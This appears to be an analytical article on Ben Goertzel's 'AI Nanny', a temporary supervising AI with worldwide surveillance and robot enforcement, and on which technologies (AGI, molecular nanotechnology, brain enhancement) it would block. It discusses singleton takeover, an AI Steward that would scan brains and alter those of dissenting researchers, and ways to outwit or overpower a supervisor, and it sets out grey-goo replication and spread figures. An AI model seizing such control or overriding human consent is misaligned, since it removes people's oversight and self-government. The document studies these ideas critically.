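# A supervising AI that would hold back molecular nanotechnology and radical brain enhancement

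## The proposal for a temporary supervising AI

A supervising AI is a proposed machine that would use worldwide powers of surveillance and enforcement to stop people from developing certain technologies too early. The best-known version is the "AI Nanny", which Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and company founder, described in 2011 and again in 2012. It would hold power for a limited term, 200 years in his sketch, and then give way to a more intelligent successor. One of the technologies at issue is molecular nanotechnology, a proposed form of manufacturing in which programmable molecular machines build products by placing atoms or molecules exactly. Another is radical brain enhancement, which means raising human intelligence well beyond its present range by genetic, surgical, electronic or computational means. In essays of 2004 and 2011, Goertzel named nanotechnology as a danger but did not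 name brain enhancement as one. The case for holding back brain enhancement is inferred from what he wrote about rival intelligences.

### The Singularity, and why anyone would delay it

The supervising AI would delay the Singularity, a rapid rise of intelligence far beyond the human level, after which people can no longer predict or steer events. The statistician I. J. Good gave the core argument in 1965, and the philosopher David Chalmers laid it out in steps in *The Singularity* (2010). People first build a human-level AI, roughly what others call artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do the full range of intellectual work people can do. Better versions of the same methods then produce a machine more intelligent than any human. Because this machine is also better than people at designing machines, it designs a more intelligent one, which does the same in turn. The process eventually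 produces superintelligence, an intellect far above the best human minds in nearly every field. Chalmers sets the threshold at a mind as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10 per cent gain instead allowed only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, intelligence would rise by only about a fifth in total, and there would be no intelligence explosion. Chalmers considers such diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle but still finds a runaway process plausible enough to plan for.

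Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, did not want to prevent the Singularity. He looked forward to the end of scarcity, disease and death, and to some copies of himself ascending to "godhood". But in his view, nobody knew how to launch a Singularity that would reliably turn out well. His friend Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, was willing to accept human extinction if the successors were better than us. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, wanted to go straight to "Friendly AI", a vastly superhuman system whose benevolence survives its own self-improvement. Goertzel thought this would need astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science, whereas a series of moderate advances might be enough to produce human-level AI and molecular assemblers. These dangerous technologies could therefore arrive well before Friendly AI.

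### Why relinquishment looked unenforceable

The other obvious response is relinquishment, which means deciding not to develop a technology or part of one. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued for a broad version in 2000. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained relinquishment", which gives up only selected parts of a field. Goertzel thought neither version could be sustained.

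Joy's version fails because of rivalry. Power is spread among many interlocking states and corporations, and if some of them curtailed their research, many others would continue. Goertzel argues that if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would most likely see an opportunity rather than follow its example. Chalmers heard the same reasoning from cadets and staff at West Point. Their consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to develop it first. This evidence is anecdotal, but it comes from people close to the institution that would have to impose the restraint. The Singularity Institute added that the benefits of AI would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) wants such machines postponed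 until they are reliably stable and obedient, but he too warns against counting on restraint.

Goertzel's objection to Kurzweil was that a selective ban gets harder to enforce with every year of progress. He thought regulators were slow and unsophisticated, while each advance lets people cause more destruction with less money, education and intelligence. Kurzweil granted that the hardest issue is how finely to draw the lines between what to ban and what to allow, but he believed people could resolve it. Goertzel doubted that they could without an AI to guide them and enforce the result.

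He asserts that the cost of destruction is falling but offers no data. Rivalry is also a problem for his own scheme, since he concedes that installing a Nanny would take either a seizure of power by one party or more cooperation among the leading governments than exists today. But a Nanny needs that cooperation only once, at the start, while relinquishment needs it indefinitely. Either route to a Nanny would end in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order in which a single agency has the highest decision-making power and can prevent threats to its supremacy.

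### The 2011 design

The machine that Goertzel describes is an AGI program somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above us as we are above apes. It has connections to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, online and in physical space. It controls a massive force of robots and can reach into building automation, robot factories and self-driving cars. Its architecture contains an explicit set of goals, and it takes whatever actions it calculates will best achieve them. The preprogrammed goals include seven elements:

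1. a strong inhibition against modifying those goals;
2. a strong inhibition against rapidly modifying its own general intelligence;
3. a mandate to hand over control of the world, within 200 years, to an AI more intelligent than itself;
4. a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the practical scarcity of common goods such as food, water, housing and computers;
5. a mandate to block any new technology that could keep it from achieving the rest of its goals;
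6. a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance;
7. a mandate to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it may be misinterpreting its original goals.

Goertzel calls this a rough sketch of a class of systems, not a specification, and he admits that nobody has a perfect way to make such goals precise. He describes the machine's intelligence as "mildly superhuman", although the gap he has in mind is large, like the one between humans and apes. He wants the machine to be clever enough to recognise a threat before its human makers do, and compares it to a highly intelligent person overseeing the projects of a room full of chimps. It must also stay well short of superintelligence, or switching it on would itself start the Singularity.

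The list doesn't name any specific technology. The AI's prohibitions depend on what endangers its other goals, so they could cover a rival AI, a weapon able to wreck its infrastructure, or a person whose enhanced brain could outwit it, and they could change from decade to decade.

After 200 years, the Nanny would hand control to a more intelligent AI, not back to governments or the public. Somebody would have to design that successor while the Nanny was under orders to block threatening technologies, and the 2011 essay does not explain how the Nanny would tell permitted research from forbidden research. Goertzel says the 200-year figure is somewhat arbitrary. If the hard problems remained unsolved, he would consider launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, so the limit might not be firm.

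### The five premises

Goertzel rests the case for trying to build the machine on five premises:

1. It is impracticable to halt the exponential advance of technology, even if one wanted to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do greater damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. As technology advances, people increasingly lack the ability to monitor its development worldwide and to forestall radically dangerous events.
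4. An AI Nanny is a significantly easier technical problem than an AI, or other technology, with a predictably high probability of launching a positive Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technologies is undesirable.

Goertzel classes the last claim as normative and the other four as empirical, likely but not certain. His argument is roughly that dangerous capabilities keep arriving and getting cheaper, while human institutions are falling behind in monitoring them. Protection must therefore come from something that can monitor them better than people can. A benevolent superintelligence would do, but a Nanny is easier to build and so can come first. Because a permanent constraint would be bad in itself, the Nanny would have a limited term. Goertzel concludes that trying to build one is "probably a good idea", and he compares it to government, which he finds offensive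 but would not want to do without.

Strictly, the premises do not establish Goertzel's conclusion, because they leave open whether the machine would work once built and whether its own risks are smaller than the ones it removes. He fills this gap by comparing the proposal with alternatives, agreeing that the idea is odious and asking critics for a realistic option that is less so. The claim that nobody can halt technology must mean only that human institutions cannot halt it, because if nothing could, a Nanny could not either.

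The proposal depends mainly on the claim that a Nanny AI would be easier to build than a Friendly AI. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems that Friendly AI poses. If they are right, Goertzel's reason for building the Nanny first no longer holds.

### AI Buddha and AI Big Brother

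Goertzel had described the idea seven years earlier, in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), which presents two strong options for the future. The "AI Buddha" repeatedly rewrites itself and becomes vastly superintelligent, under a principle he calls Voluntary Joyous Growth, which is to maximise happiness, growth and choice. The "AI Big Brother" is a dictator that has stability as a main goal, keeps humanity peaceful and prosperous, and stops anyone from creating overly advanced technologies. In 2004 he leaned towards the Buddha, though he thought it riskier. He proposed to experiment with fairly primitive AIs first and to build Big Brother only if self-modifying AGI then looked too dangerous. By 2011 he had moved, "gradually and reluctantly", towards a guardian AI.

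The 2004 essay is more specific than its successor about the technologies. A molecular assembler, a device that would build things molecule by molecule, is profoundly dangerous in the hands of unreliable human beings, and so is an advanced genetic engineering laboratory. Nanotechnology is also a road to AI, because whoever had it could build extremely powerful hardware to run an AGI. Goertzel then lists six possible remedies:

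- renouncing advanced technology;
- changing human culture and psychology;
- developing technical and cultural safeguards;
- altering the brain or the genome so that the urge to destroy weakens;
- giving less destructively irrational AGIs primary power over the other dangerous technologies;
- building AGIs that do not seek to improve themselves and that keep people from destructive acts and from control of destructive technologies.

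He rates the last three as the most likely to succeed. He therefore presents brain modification as a cure, but he doubts that it would spread because so many people would refuse it, whereas a small group could build an AGI without general consent.

Goertzel also considers enhancement as a tool for enforcement. He supposes that safeguards could only work if a limited class of people had some highly advanced technology and used it to monitor everyone else. His candidates for that technology are AGI, molecular nanotechnology and "intelligence-enhancing biotech", so the enforcers could be using the same technologies that could be dangerous if widely available.

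Goertzel suspects that such a regime would need an AGI at its centre, which he calls the Singularity Steward. He writes that it might learn to scan human brains worldwide in real time, to prevent murderous thoughts and thoughts about developing molecular assemblers or self-modifying AIs. In extreme cases it might alter the brains of rebellious AGI researchers. It would also prevent the creation of beings whose intelligence could compete with its own, which is the closest the essay comes to a ban on radical brain enhancement. A sufficiently enhanced person would be such a being, though Goertzel does not say so. Chalmers's view supports this inference, since he treats brain enhancement as a separate path to greater-than-human intelligence, in which an enhanced mind may find further enhancements that we could not. He expects biology to limit this process, so that it would be at best the first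 stage of an intelligence explosion.

Unlike the later Nanny, the Steward has no fixed term. It would experiment with the dangerous technologies itself, slowly and together with selected human scientists, and would take no step towards a radical transformation of mind and life unless it and the vast majority of human beings agreed. This handles the problem of permitted research better than the 2011 design does, but it leaves the end date open.

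### Yudkowsky's Sysop

A few years earlier, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) had described a machine in a comparable position, a superintelligence acting as an "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system. One section is titled "The Sysop Scenario", after the system operator of a computer network. A correspondent worried that such a machine would have to serve as protector and mediator forever unless its makers programmed it to stop. In a mailing-list message of March 2001, Yudkowsky rejected the word "programmed", saying that a Sysop is a Friendly superintelligence that has itself decided that the arrangement serves people best. In another message, he called the scenario a prediction, not a decision, and left it to the first Friendly superintelligence to judge whether the world needed a Sysop.

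Unlike the Sysop, which would come after superintelligence and set its own terms, the Nanny would come before it and work under terms written by people. Yudkowsky had a principled reason to avoid an arrangement like the Nanny. *Creating Friendly AI* rules out any safety measure that relies on the AI having limited intelligence, because it might work very well for a while but would fail utterly in the long run. Goertzel's proposal only needs such a measure to work until the handover. The two were closer on how the guardian should leave. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky pictures a beneficial superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it any more. He adds that he may not program this wish directly into a Friendly AI.

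### Chalmers and the 2012 paper

The academic version of the Nanny began as a response to Chalmers, who had asked what might stop a Singularity that was otherwise on its way. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles were "motivational", meaning either a loss of will or active prevention by legal, financial or military means, though he found it far from obvious that any would arise. Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, offers the Nanny as one plausible way such an obstacle could arise. The Nanny is a case of prevention more than of lost will, since people would build it on purpose while others still wanted to press ahead. The paper also loosens the time limit, so that the machine might delay the Singularity until people understand it better, or prevent it forever. The 2011 premises cannot support a permanent version, because one of them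 rejects permanent constraint.

Goertzel remained open to alternatives to the Nanny. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) looks for ways to improve the odds of friendly AGI while development continues, and rejects the idea that the only choices are holding AGI back or proceeding blindly.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers calls the idea worth serious consideration but raises a worry that he does not find among those Goertzel considers. A Nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, because it must also be able to act as a guardian. By the time a Nanny exists at one level of intelligence, somebody will probably have built an unsupervised AI at the next level, making the Nanny obsolete. An enormous joint project with far more resources than any competitor might avoid this. Chalmers doubts that such coordination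 is feasible, and he warns that if even one project broke away before the Nanny was complete, the world could end up worse off than if nobody had tried.

Chalmers's objection still applies if Goertzel is right that the Nanny would be easier to build than a machine that could deliver a good Singularity, as it may well be. Chalmers compares the Nanny with a machine that comes with no guarantees, which would be easier still. Goertzel's analogy of the room full of chimps does not answer this, since it assumes that the Nanny is already running. His best answer is the one he gave in 2011 to people who called the engineering too hard, that the Manhattan Project did amazing things because its makers wanted to win a war. But the Nanny would have to be finished before every easier AI project in the world, a constraint the Manhattan Project did not face.

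## Deciding which technologies to prohibit

Under its only rule of prohibition, Goertzel's Nanny must block any technology that could stop it from achieving its other goals. A technology could do that in three ways. It could kill very many people, which would defeat the mandate to end involuntary death. It could produce a mind that the Nanny cannot match, which could take control long before the planned handover. Or it could blind or overpower the Nanny, for example by destroying its sensors or defeating its robots. These dangers lead to different bans, although the rule does not distinguish between them.

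### Three tests in one rule

Goertzel worries about each danger in the 2011 essay. His example of mass killing is an alliance between terrorists and a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training. He discusses rival minds in answering the objection that somebody might create a technology smarter than the Nanny. He touches on overpowering in a reply to Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher whose work suggested that any AI system would seek resources and power. Goertzel thought a Nanny would not have this tendency unless somebody got past its defences and created AI systems of comparable power.

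In the same reply, he says the Nanny would be smarter and more powerful than any human and would aim to keep it that way for 200 years, a goal missing from his list. This is the nearest the 2011 essay comes to a ban on radical brain enhancement. A person who became more intelligent than the Nanny would break this condition even without hostile intent.

The three tests also have different thresholds. Whether a technology could kill a billion people has little to do with the Nanny's intelligence, but whether it could produce a mind the Nanny can't match depends on it. The Nanny would be so much more intelligent than humans that people could enhance themselves a good deal without reaching that limit. The limit would hardly rise, though, because the Nanny would not rapidly improve itself. The overpowering test would affect ordinary life most. Taken literally, it could cover strong encryption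 or a room that blocks the Nanny's sensors, though neither would hurt anyone.

The table applies the tests to mature forms of six technologies, three of which need defining. A brain-computer interface carries signals directly between a brain and a machine. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that brain does. Synthetic biology is the design and construction of new organisms.

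| Technology | Could it kill very many people? | Could it produce a mind the supervisor cannot match? | Could it blind or overpower the supervisor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Yes, if its goals are hostile or badly specified | Yes, by improving itself | Yes, by outwitting it or taking over its machines |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Yes, through weapons or self-replicating devices | Not by itself, but it could supply the computers and brain scans | Yes, through new weapons |
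| Genetic enhancement | Not directly | Perhaps, over several generations | Only through what enhanced people go on to invent |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Not directly | Perhaps, if brain and computer work closely enough together | Only through what their users go on to do |
| Whole brain emulation | Not directly | Yes, if somebody improves the copies; speed alone may not be enough | Possibly, if many fast copies work together |
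| Synthetic biology | Yes, through engineered diseases | Not by itself, though it could help genetic enhancement | Unlikely, since a disease does not infect machines |

These entries are judgements, some firmer than others. The entries for nanotechnology draw on two papers by Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued that a single release of a destructive, self-replicating nanobot could destroy the biosphere. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he expected mature molecular manufacturing to yield weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. A supervisor that depends on robots and networks would presumably be vulnerable to such weapons. In a later essay, *Existential Risk*, he names advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence as significant sources of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival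 or long-term future.

Whether to prohibit emulation is harder to decide. Bostrom points out that copying an uploaded mind would cost almost nothing beyond the hardware, and the copies could run much faster than a brain. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his guards and, after some years of his own time, talks his way out. But Vinge called this only "weak superhumanity", and he doubted that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of dog life. If the Nanny is as far above us as we are above apes, a fast human mind might still not be its equal.

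Only AGI meets all three tests directly. Molecular nanotechnology meets two and contributes to the third. Radical brain enhancement meets almost none of them except the one about rival minds, so a supervisor concerned only with preventing mass death would restrict pathogens and molecular assemblers but not brain enhancement. Prohibiting brain enhancement also requires the premise that nobody should be allowed to rival the supervisor.

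### Why closing one route leaves others open

If the purpose is to prevent an unmatched mind, a ban on AGI alone would not do it. Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence could arise:

- computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that the person using the computer counts as superhuman;
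- biological improvement of the human intellect.

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives his later list of routes to superhuman intelligence as artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. The main addition is emulation. Both writers infer that having several routes makes superhuman intelligence more likely.

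Banning a single technology might achieve little. Suppose, for illustration, that each of Bostrom's five routes independently had a 30 per cent chance of success within a century. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Completely closing one route would lower that only to 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. Closing a route that is far more likely to succeed than the others would achieve much more, so the case for a broad ban depends on how unequal the routes are.

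A supervising AI could not ban worldwide networks, because it would watch the world through them. Yet Vinge thought the internet was progressing faster than any of the other projects he discussed and might bring on the Singularity first. Intelligence amplification, his name for making people more capable through computers, would also be hard to prohibit. He counted every improvement in finding and sharing information as an increase over natural intelligence, and he thought most developers did not recognise that they were amplifying intelligence. A supervisor would have to decide how much amplification counts as radical, since forbidding all of it would mean forbidding better search engines.

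### How the routes feed each other

That calculation assumes the routes are independent, which is unrealistic because progress on one often speeds up another. The most obvious link is computer hardware. Three of Vinge's four routes depend largely on it, and Bostrom expects molecular manufacturing to provide very powerful computers. More computing power would also help people build AI they do not understand. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), Bostrom warns against brute-force methods such as genetic algorithms, which develop programs through repeated variation and selection, because massive hardware can partly replace insight.

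The extreme case would be to rerun evolution on a computer until it produced intelligence. A commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* says Bostrom estimates that this would take 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOPS-years, where one FLOPS-year is one arithmetic operation per second for a year. The commenter reckons that 500 billion dollars would buy about 10²⁰, which is 10 to 20 orders of magnitude too little. Another participant objects that the estimate covers only the simulated neurons and leaves out the computation needed to test how intelligent each creature is. Clever shortcuts, however, might reduce the total enormously. Nanotechnology could matter even if it didn't make this project feasible, because cheaper computing would make every brute-force method easier.

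Emulation depends on several of the other technologies. As Bostrom describes it, technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software, itself a form of AI, would then trace the connections, and a supercomputer would run the resulting model together with models of how each type of neuron behaves. Bostrom also thought nanotechnology would make uploading much easier. Before emulation worked, he expected the research to lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying it faithfully. A supervisor that banned AGI but allowed emulation research could therefore still end up with AGI.

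Genetic enhancement would speed up AI development by producing better computer scientists, and AI could lead to nanotechnology. Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop any technology we can now foresee, including molecular manufacturing. The Nanny would be less capable than a superintelligence, but it would be designed to be a better researcher than any human, so it might well be able to develop the technologies it was withholding.

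Because of these links, banning nanotechnology would also slow emulation and some kinds of AI, which makes it a more important target than its row in the table suggests. The case for banning genetic enhancement is weaker than its row suggests, because a ban would remove one thing that speeds up AI but also deprive the world of more capable people to supervise it.

### Which technology should come first

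If bans can't be fully enforced, the order in which technologies arrive may be easier to influence than whether they arrive. Bostrom thought it probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. He instead proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, drugs, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it would mean deploying defences before many independent powers had the means of attack.

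The principle does not require anyone to stop technology permanently. *Differential technological development* quotes a conjecture from *Superintelligence* that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that a possible technology could provide. Even if that is so, people can still affect the order in which they obtain them. A Nanny with a 200-year term is also consistent with the conjecture. Bostrom's doubts about bans concerned a world with many autonomous powers and relatively limited surveillance, and a Nanny would change those circumstances.

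Bostrom applied the principle to AI and nanotechnology and concluded that superintelligence should come first. We will have to face its dangers at some point, and once it exists, it could shorten the dangerous interval between the first destructive nanobots and adequate defences against them. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The 2003 paper adds that if nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive the risks of both technologies, while an early superintelligence might remove the nanotechnology risk.

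Whether Bostrom is right to put superintelligence before nanotechnology depends on how much safer a later superintelligence would be. Let E be the chance of surviving superintelligence if it arrives early, L the chance if it arrives late, and N the chance of surviving nanotechnology without a superintelligence's help. A generous assumption is that a superintelligence that turned out well would eliminate the risk from nanotechnology. The chance of surviving both is then E if superintelligence comes first and N × L if nanotechnology does. If E and L are equal, superintelligence first is safer as long as nanotechnology carries any risk. But if N is 0.8 and L is 0.9, nanotechnology first gives a 0.72 chance of survival, so superintelligence first is safer only if E is above 0.72.

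Goertzel's plan adds another probability, M, that the Nanny works without causing a disaster. If it holds back both technologies until a well-prepared handover, the chance of survival is M × L. With E at 0.75 and the other values as before, the Nanny is the best option only if M is above about 0.83. The figures are invented, but the comparison shows where Goertzel and Bostrom disagree. Goertzel's case depends on extra time making superintelligence much safer, and on the Nanny being much safer than an early superintelligence. Bostrom's argument assumes little benefit from delay, although he does ask for "great care" along with speed.

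Bostrom allowed one main exception to his order: if uploading were a safer way to reach superintelligence than AI, nanotechnology might deserve to come first because it would help with uploading. He also listed intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance among the technologies to pursue as vigorously as possible. In the 2014 article he still found it attractive to enhance human cognition first, even though this would bring machine superintelligence sooner, because more competent humans would oversee its arrival. His principle can therefore favour a technology that Goertzel's rule would forbid, at least in its radical forms. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, sensibly treats slowing machine superintelligence and slowing cognitive enhancement as separate policies.

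### The routes in 2026

In 2014, human-level AI and brain emulation seemed likely to arrive closer together than they do now. Bostrom cited a survey of AI researchers that gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* estimates that the technologies for emulation will arrive very roughly mid-century. But experts were already divided on emulation. In a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, 46 per cent of participants at AGI conferences thought it might contribute to human-level AI, but none of the respondents from the hundred most-cited AI authors did.

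By 2026 AI systems were doing part of the work of AI research, while other routes to superhuman intelligence were advancing far more slowly. Vinge had guessed that intelligence amplification would be much easier than pure AI. So far AI has advanced faster than human-computer interfaces, although a researcher working with an AI assistant is also the kind of human-computer team he wanted. Genetic enhancement is slow because human generations are at least about 15 years apart, by Bostrom's estimate, and more funding cannot shorten that interval.

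This is mixed news for a plan that needs AGI first. The Nanny no longer has to wait for a distant technology, and Bostrom's preferred order of AI before nanotechnology is coming about without anyone enforcing it. But AI, the only technology that directly meets all three tests, is also the one that must advance furthest before the ban can start. Automated research could also shorten the time between levels of AI, which strengthens Chalmers's worry that an unsupervised AI at the next level would overtake the Nanny. The Nanny's first and most urgent task would therefore be to stop other AIs.

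Nanotechnology and brain enhancement still belong on the list. They advance slowly while human researchers do most of the work, but AGI could change that, so the ban on them would begin to matter at about the time a Nanny became possible. A supervisor might even come from one of these slower routes. *First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes using an emulated person, on the grounds that such a system would be more like humans and so less risky. But someone would have to achieve emulation before anyone else built AGI, which looks harder in 2026 than it did in 2014.

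### The mandate to end disease and scarcity

The Nanny must also help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, but it would forbid some of the best tools for doing so. Bostrom expects molecular manufacturing to eliminate ageing and disease, and he says a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could end poverty. Vinge notes that even a direct brain link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. A commenter on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* sees a natural progression from treating blindness and mental illness to enhancing healthy people, with medical use providing the legal precedent. A Nanny that permitted treatment but not enhancement would have to interrupt that progression at some point.

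Goertzel's list of scarce goods includes computers, which makes the problem more acute. The Nanny would have to make computing plentiful and also prevent rival minds, which plentiful computing would make easier to create. His list does not rank the two mandates. The prohibition protects the "other goals", which include ending disease, so the rule could even count against a ban that blocked a cure.

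The conflict also affects Goertzel's defence of the long wait. One objection was that people might learn to build a Friendly AI after only 20 years and then have to wait another 180. He replied that if the Nanny worked well, nobody would die in the meantime and life would be pretty good. He was assuming that the Nanny can end involuntary death without the forbidden technologies, or that it can use them itself while denying them to everyone else. If neither is true, many people would die waiting for treatments that the ban had delayed.

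David Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, shared Goertzel's essay on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter called jimrandomh pointed out that the Nanny's successor would be a threatening technology and that nobody could prepare it without research and prototypes. Carl Shulman answered with a narrower reading of the rule, saying it probably meant "unauthorized/unsupervised advancement". On this reading, the Nanny would license dangerous work and stop any done outside its control. Approved laboratories could develop nanomedicine, test brain implants and prepare the successor.

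Bostrom had similarly suggested that temporary but effective limits on the use of molecular assemblers, with thorough monitoring, could replace a ban. Licensing suits technologies whose main danger is mass killing, since the supervisor can watch the laboratory and control what leaves it. It is less suited to rival minds, because supervising the design of a more intelligent successor would require the Nanny to judge plans it might not understand, and a mistake could give the successor control before anyone had agreed to the handover.

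## Molecular nanotechnology as a target

Nobody has built a molecular assembler, so a supervisor that wanted to ban or license one would have to work from a proposal. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, introduced the idea in a journal article in 1981, brought it to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). Some scientists still doubt that an assembler could work. But a company in Ottawa can now place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen spots on a silicon surface, which is the first step Drexler described. The Canadian government is helping to pay for the research.

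### From single molecules to a factory

Chemists normally mix molecules and let them collide at random. They influence the outcome through temperature, solvents and catalysts, but they do not choose where a particular molecule reacts. Drexler proposed using a tiny arm to choose the place. The arm would hold a reactive fragment of a molecule and press it against one spot on a workpiece, where the two would bond. When the arm pulled back, the weakest bond would break. If that was the bond between the fragment and the arm, the fragment would stay on the workpiece. Researchers call this mechanosynthesis.

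Millions of such operations would build parts such as gears, bearings and motors, mostly from stiff, diamond-like carbon. Stiffness matters because heat makes every atom vibrate, which would make a floppy arm miss its target. Other arms would then join the parts into machines, including more arms.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces Drexler's 1986 description of an assembler, which resembles a box with a robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions from a tape, and conveyors bring molecules to the arm. The arm is about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, so it can move back and forth about fifty million times as fast. Drexler assumed only a million operations a second, close to the rate of a fast enzyme.

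Building large objects would take several levels of machinery. Molecular machines would make small blocks, larger machines would combine those blocks, and still larger machines would combine the results. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains that only ten levels of assembly separate a car from its molecules if every piece consists of a thousand smaller ones. Drexler's 1992 design puts this machinery into a desktop factory that could build another factory. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas 2000) cites Drexler's calculation that such a system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds.

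### Thirty-six doublings

Drexler's best-known calculation concerns a smaller device, floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals. He estimated that its arms, tape readers, computer and other parts would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and then allowed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, the device would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 rounds of copying. If every copy immediately starts making copies of its own, the population doubles each round and ends at

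2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736,

or about 69 billion. If only the original device made copies, there would be 36.

A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so sixty-nine billion of these devices would weigh between one and two milligrams in total. They would reach a tonne after about 65 doublings, or 18 hours, which is consistent with Drexler's remark that the copies would weigh a ton in less than a day. After a full day they would weigh more than a million tonnes, if they could be kept supplied.

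Drexler's replicators need chemicals, energy and instructions, and they stop when these run out. A replicator that can feed on living things is more frightening. Freitas and Merkle trace the worry about self-reproducing machines at least to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Drexler warned in 1986 that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread on the wind and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This became known as the grey goo problem.

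### What limits grey goo

Freitas made a first attempt to quantify the problem, which he called global ecophagy. He began by considering only copying speed. Living things contain about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon, and the smallest replicator he thought plausible has about 70 million atoms and weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. To use up all that carbon, its descendants would have to outweigh it by a factor of about 7 × 10³². With continuous exponential growth, the time required is the replication time multiplied by the natural logarithm of that factor, which is about 76. A replication time of 100 seconds therefore gives 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. Freitas also tried a replication time of one second, which gives 76 seconds, but he considered this speed probably unachievable because the replicator's arms would overheat and make too many errors.

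Replicators released at a single site and carried by wind at 10 metres per second would take about a month to cover the Earth. With 10,000 evenly spaced release sites they would take six hours, and with a million, 40 minutes. Distance therefore gives some protection from an accident but very little from an attacker with aircraft.

Raw material is a harder constraint to overcome. Ordinary rock contains little carbon and almost no usable energy, so Freitas concentrated on living matter, which is short of some elements. The replicator designs he examined contain roughly 4 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, against 0.2 per cent in the human body. Waiting for enough sulphur could make each generation 19 to 41 times longer, which at the upper end would stretch a two-hour generation to about three and a half days. This limit could weaken, since a designer might find a recipe that needs less sulphur.

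A lack of energy would probably not stop the process early. A square metre of land carries about 10 kilograms of living matter, which holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy, roughly ten times what sunlight provides to that area in an eight-hour day. But diamond stores more energy than the material the replicators would consume, so they might run out of energy before they had turned all the carbon into copies. Even then, the unused carbon could end up in the air as carbon dioxide and would still be lost to living things.

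Heat was the limit Freitas emphasised most. He assumed that the chemical work would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram. Faster replicators would release the same total heat in less time, so they would warm their surroundings more. The replicators would have to spread the work over about 20 months to keep the extra warming to about 4°C, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection by climate monitoring. Finishing in 7,600 seconds would release the heat about 7,000 times as fast. Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario he examined early enough to deploy defences.

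That conclusion assumes the defences already exist. The calculation also applies to converting the whole biosphere, and an attack on one region or one crop would release much less heat. By this calculation, a supervisor would have months to respond to a slow global attack. A fast one would be conspicuous but might be over before anyone could act. Freitas also thought replicators of this kind were highly unlikely to arise by accident, because designing a machine that can digest every sort of living matter would take long, deliberate effort.

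### Factories without free-living replicators

Drexler moved away from the free-floating replicator. Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* explains that self-replication was so prominent at first because his 1981 article took biological machinery as its model. It presents Drexler's 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing."

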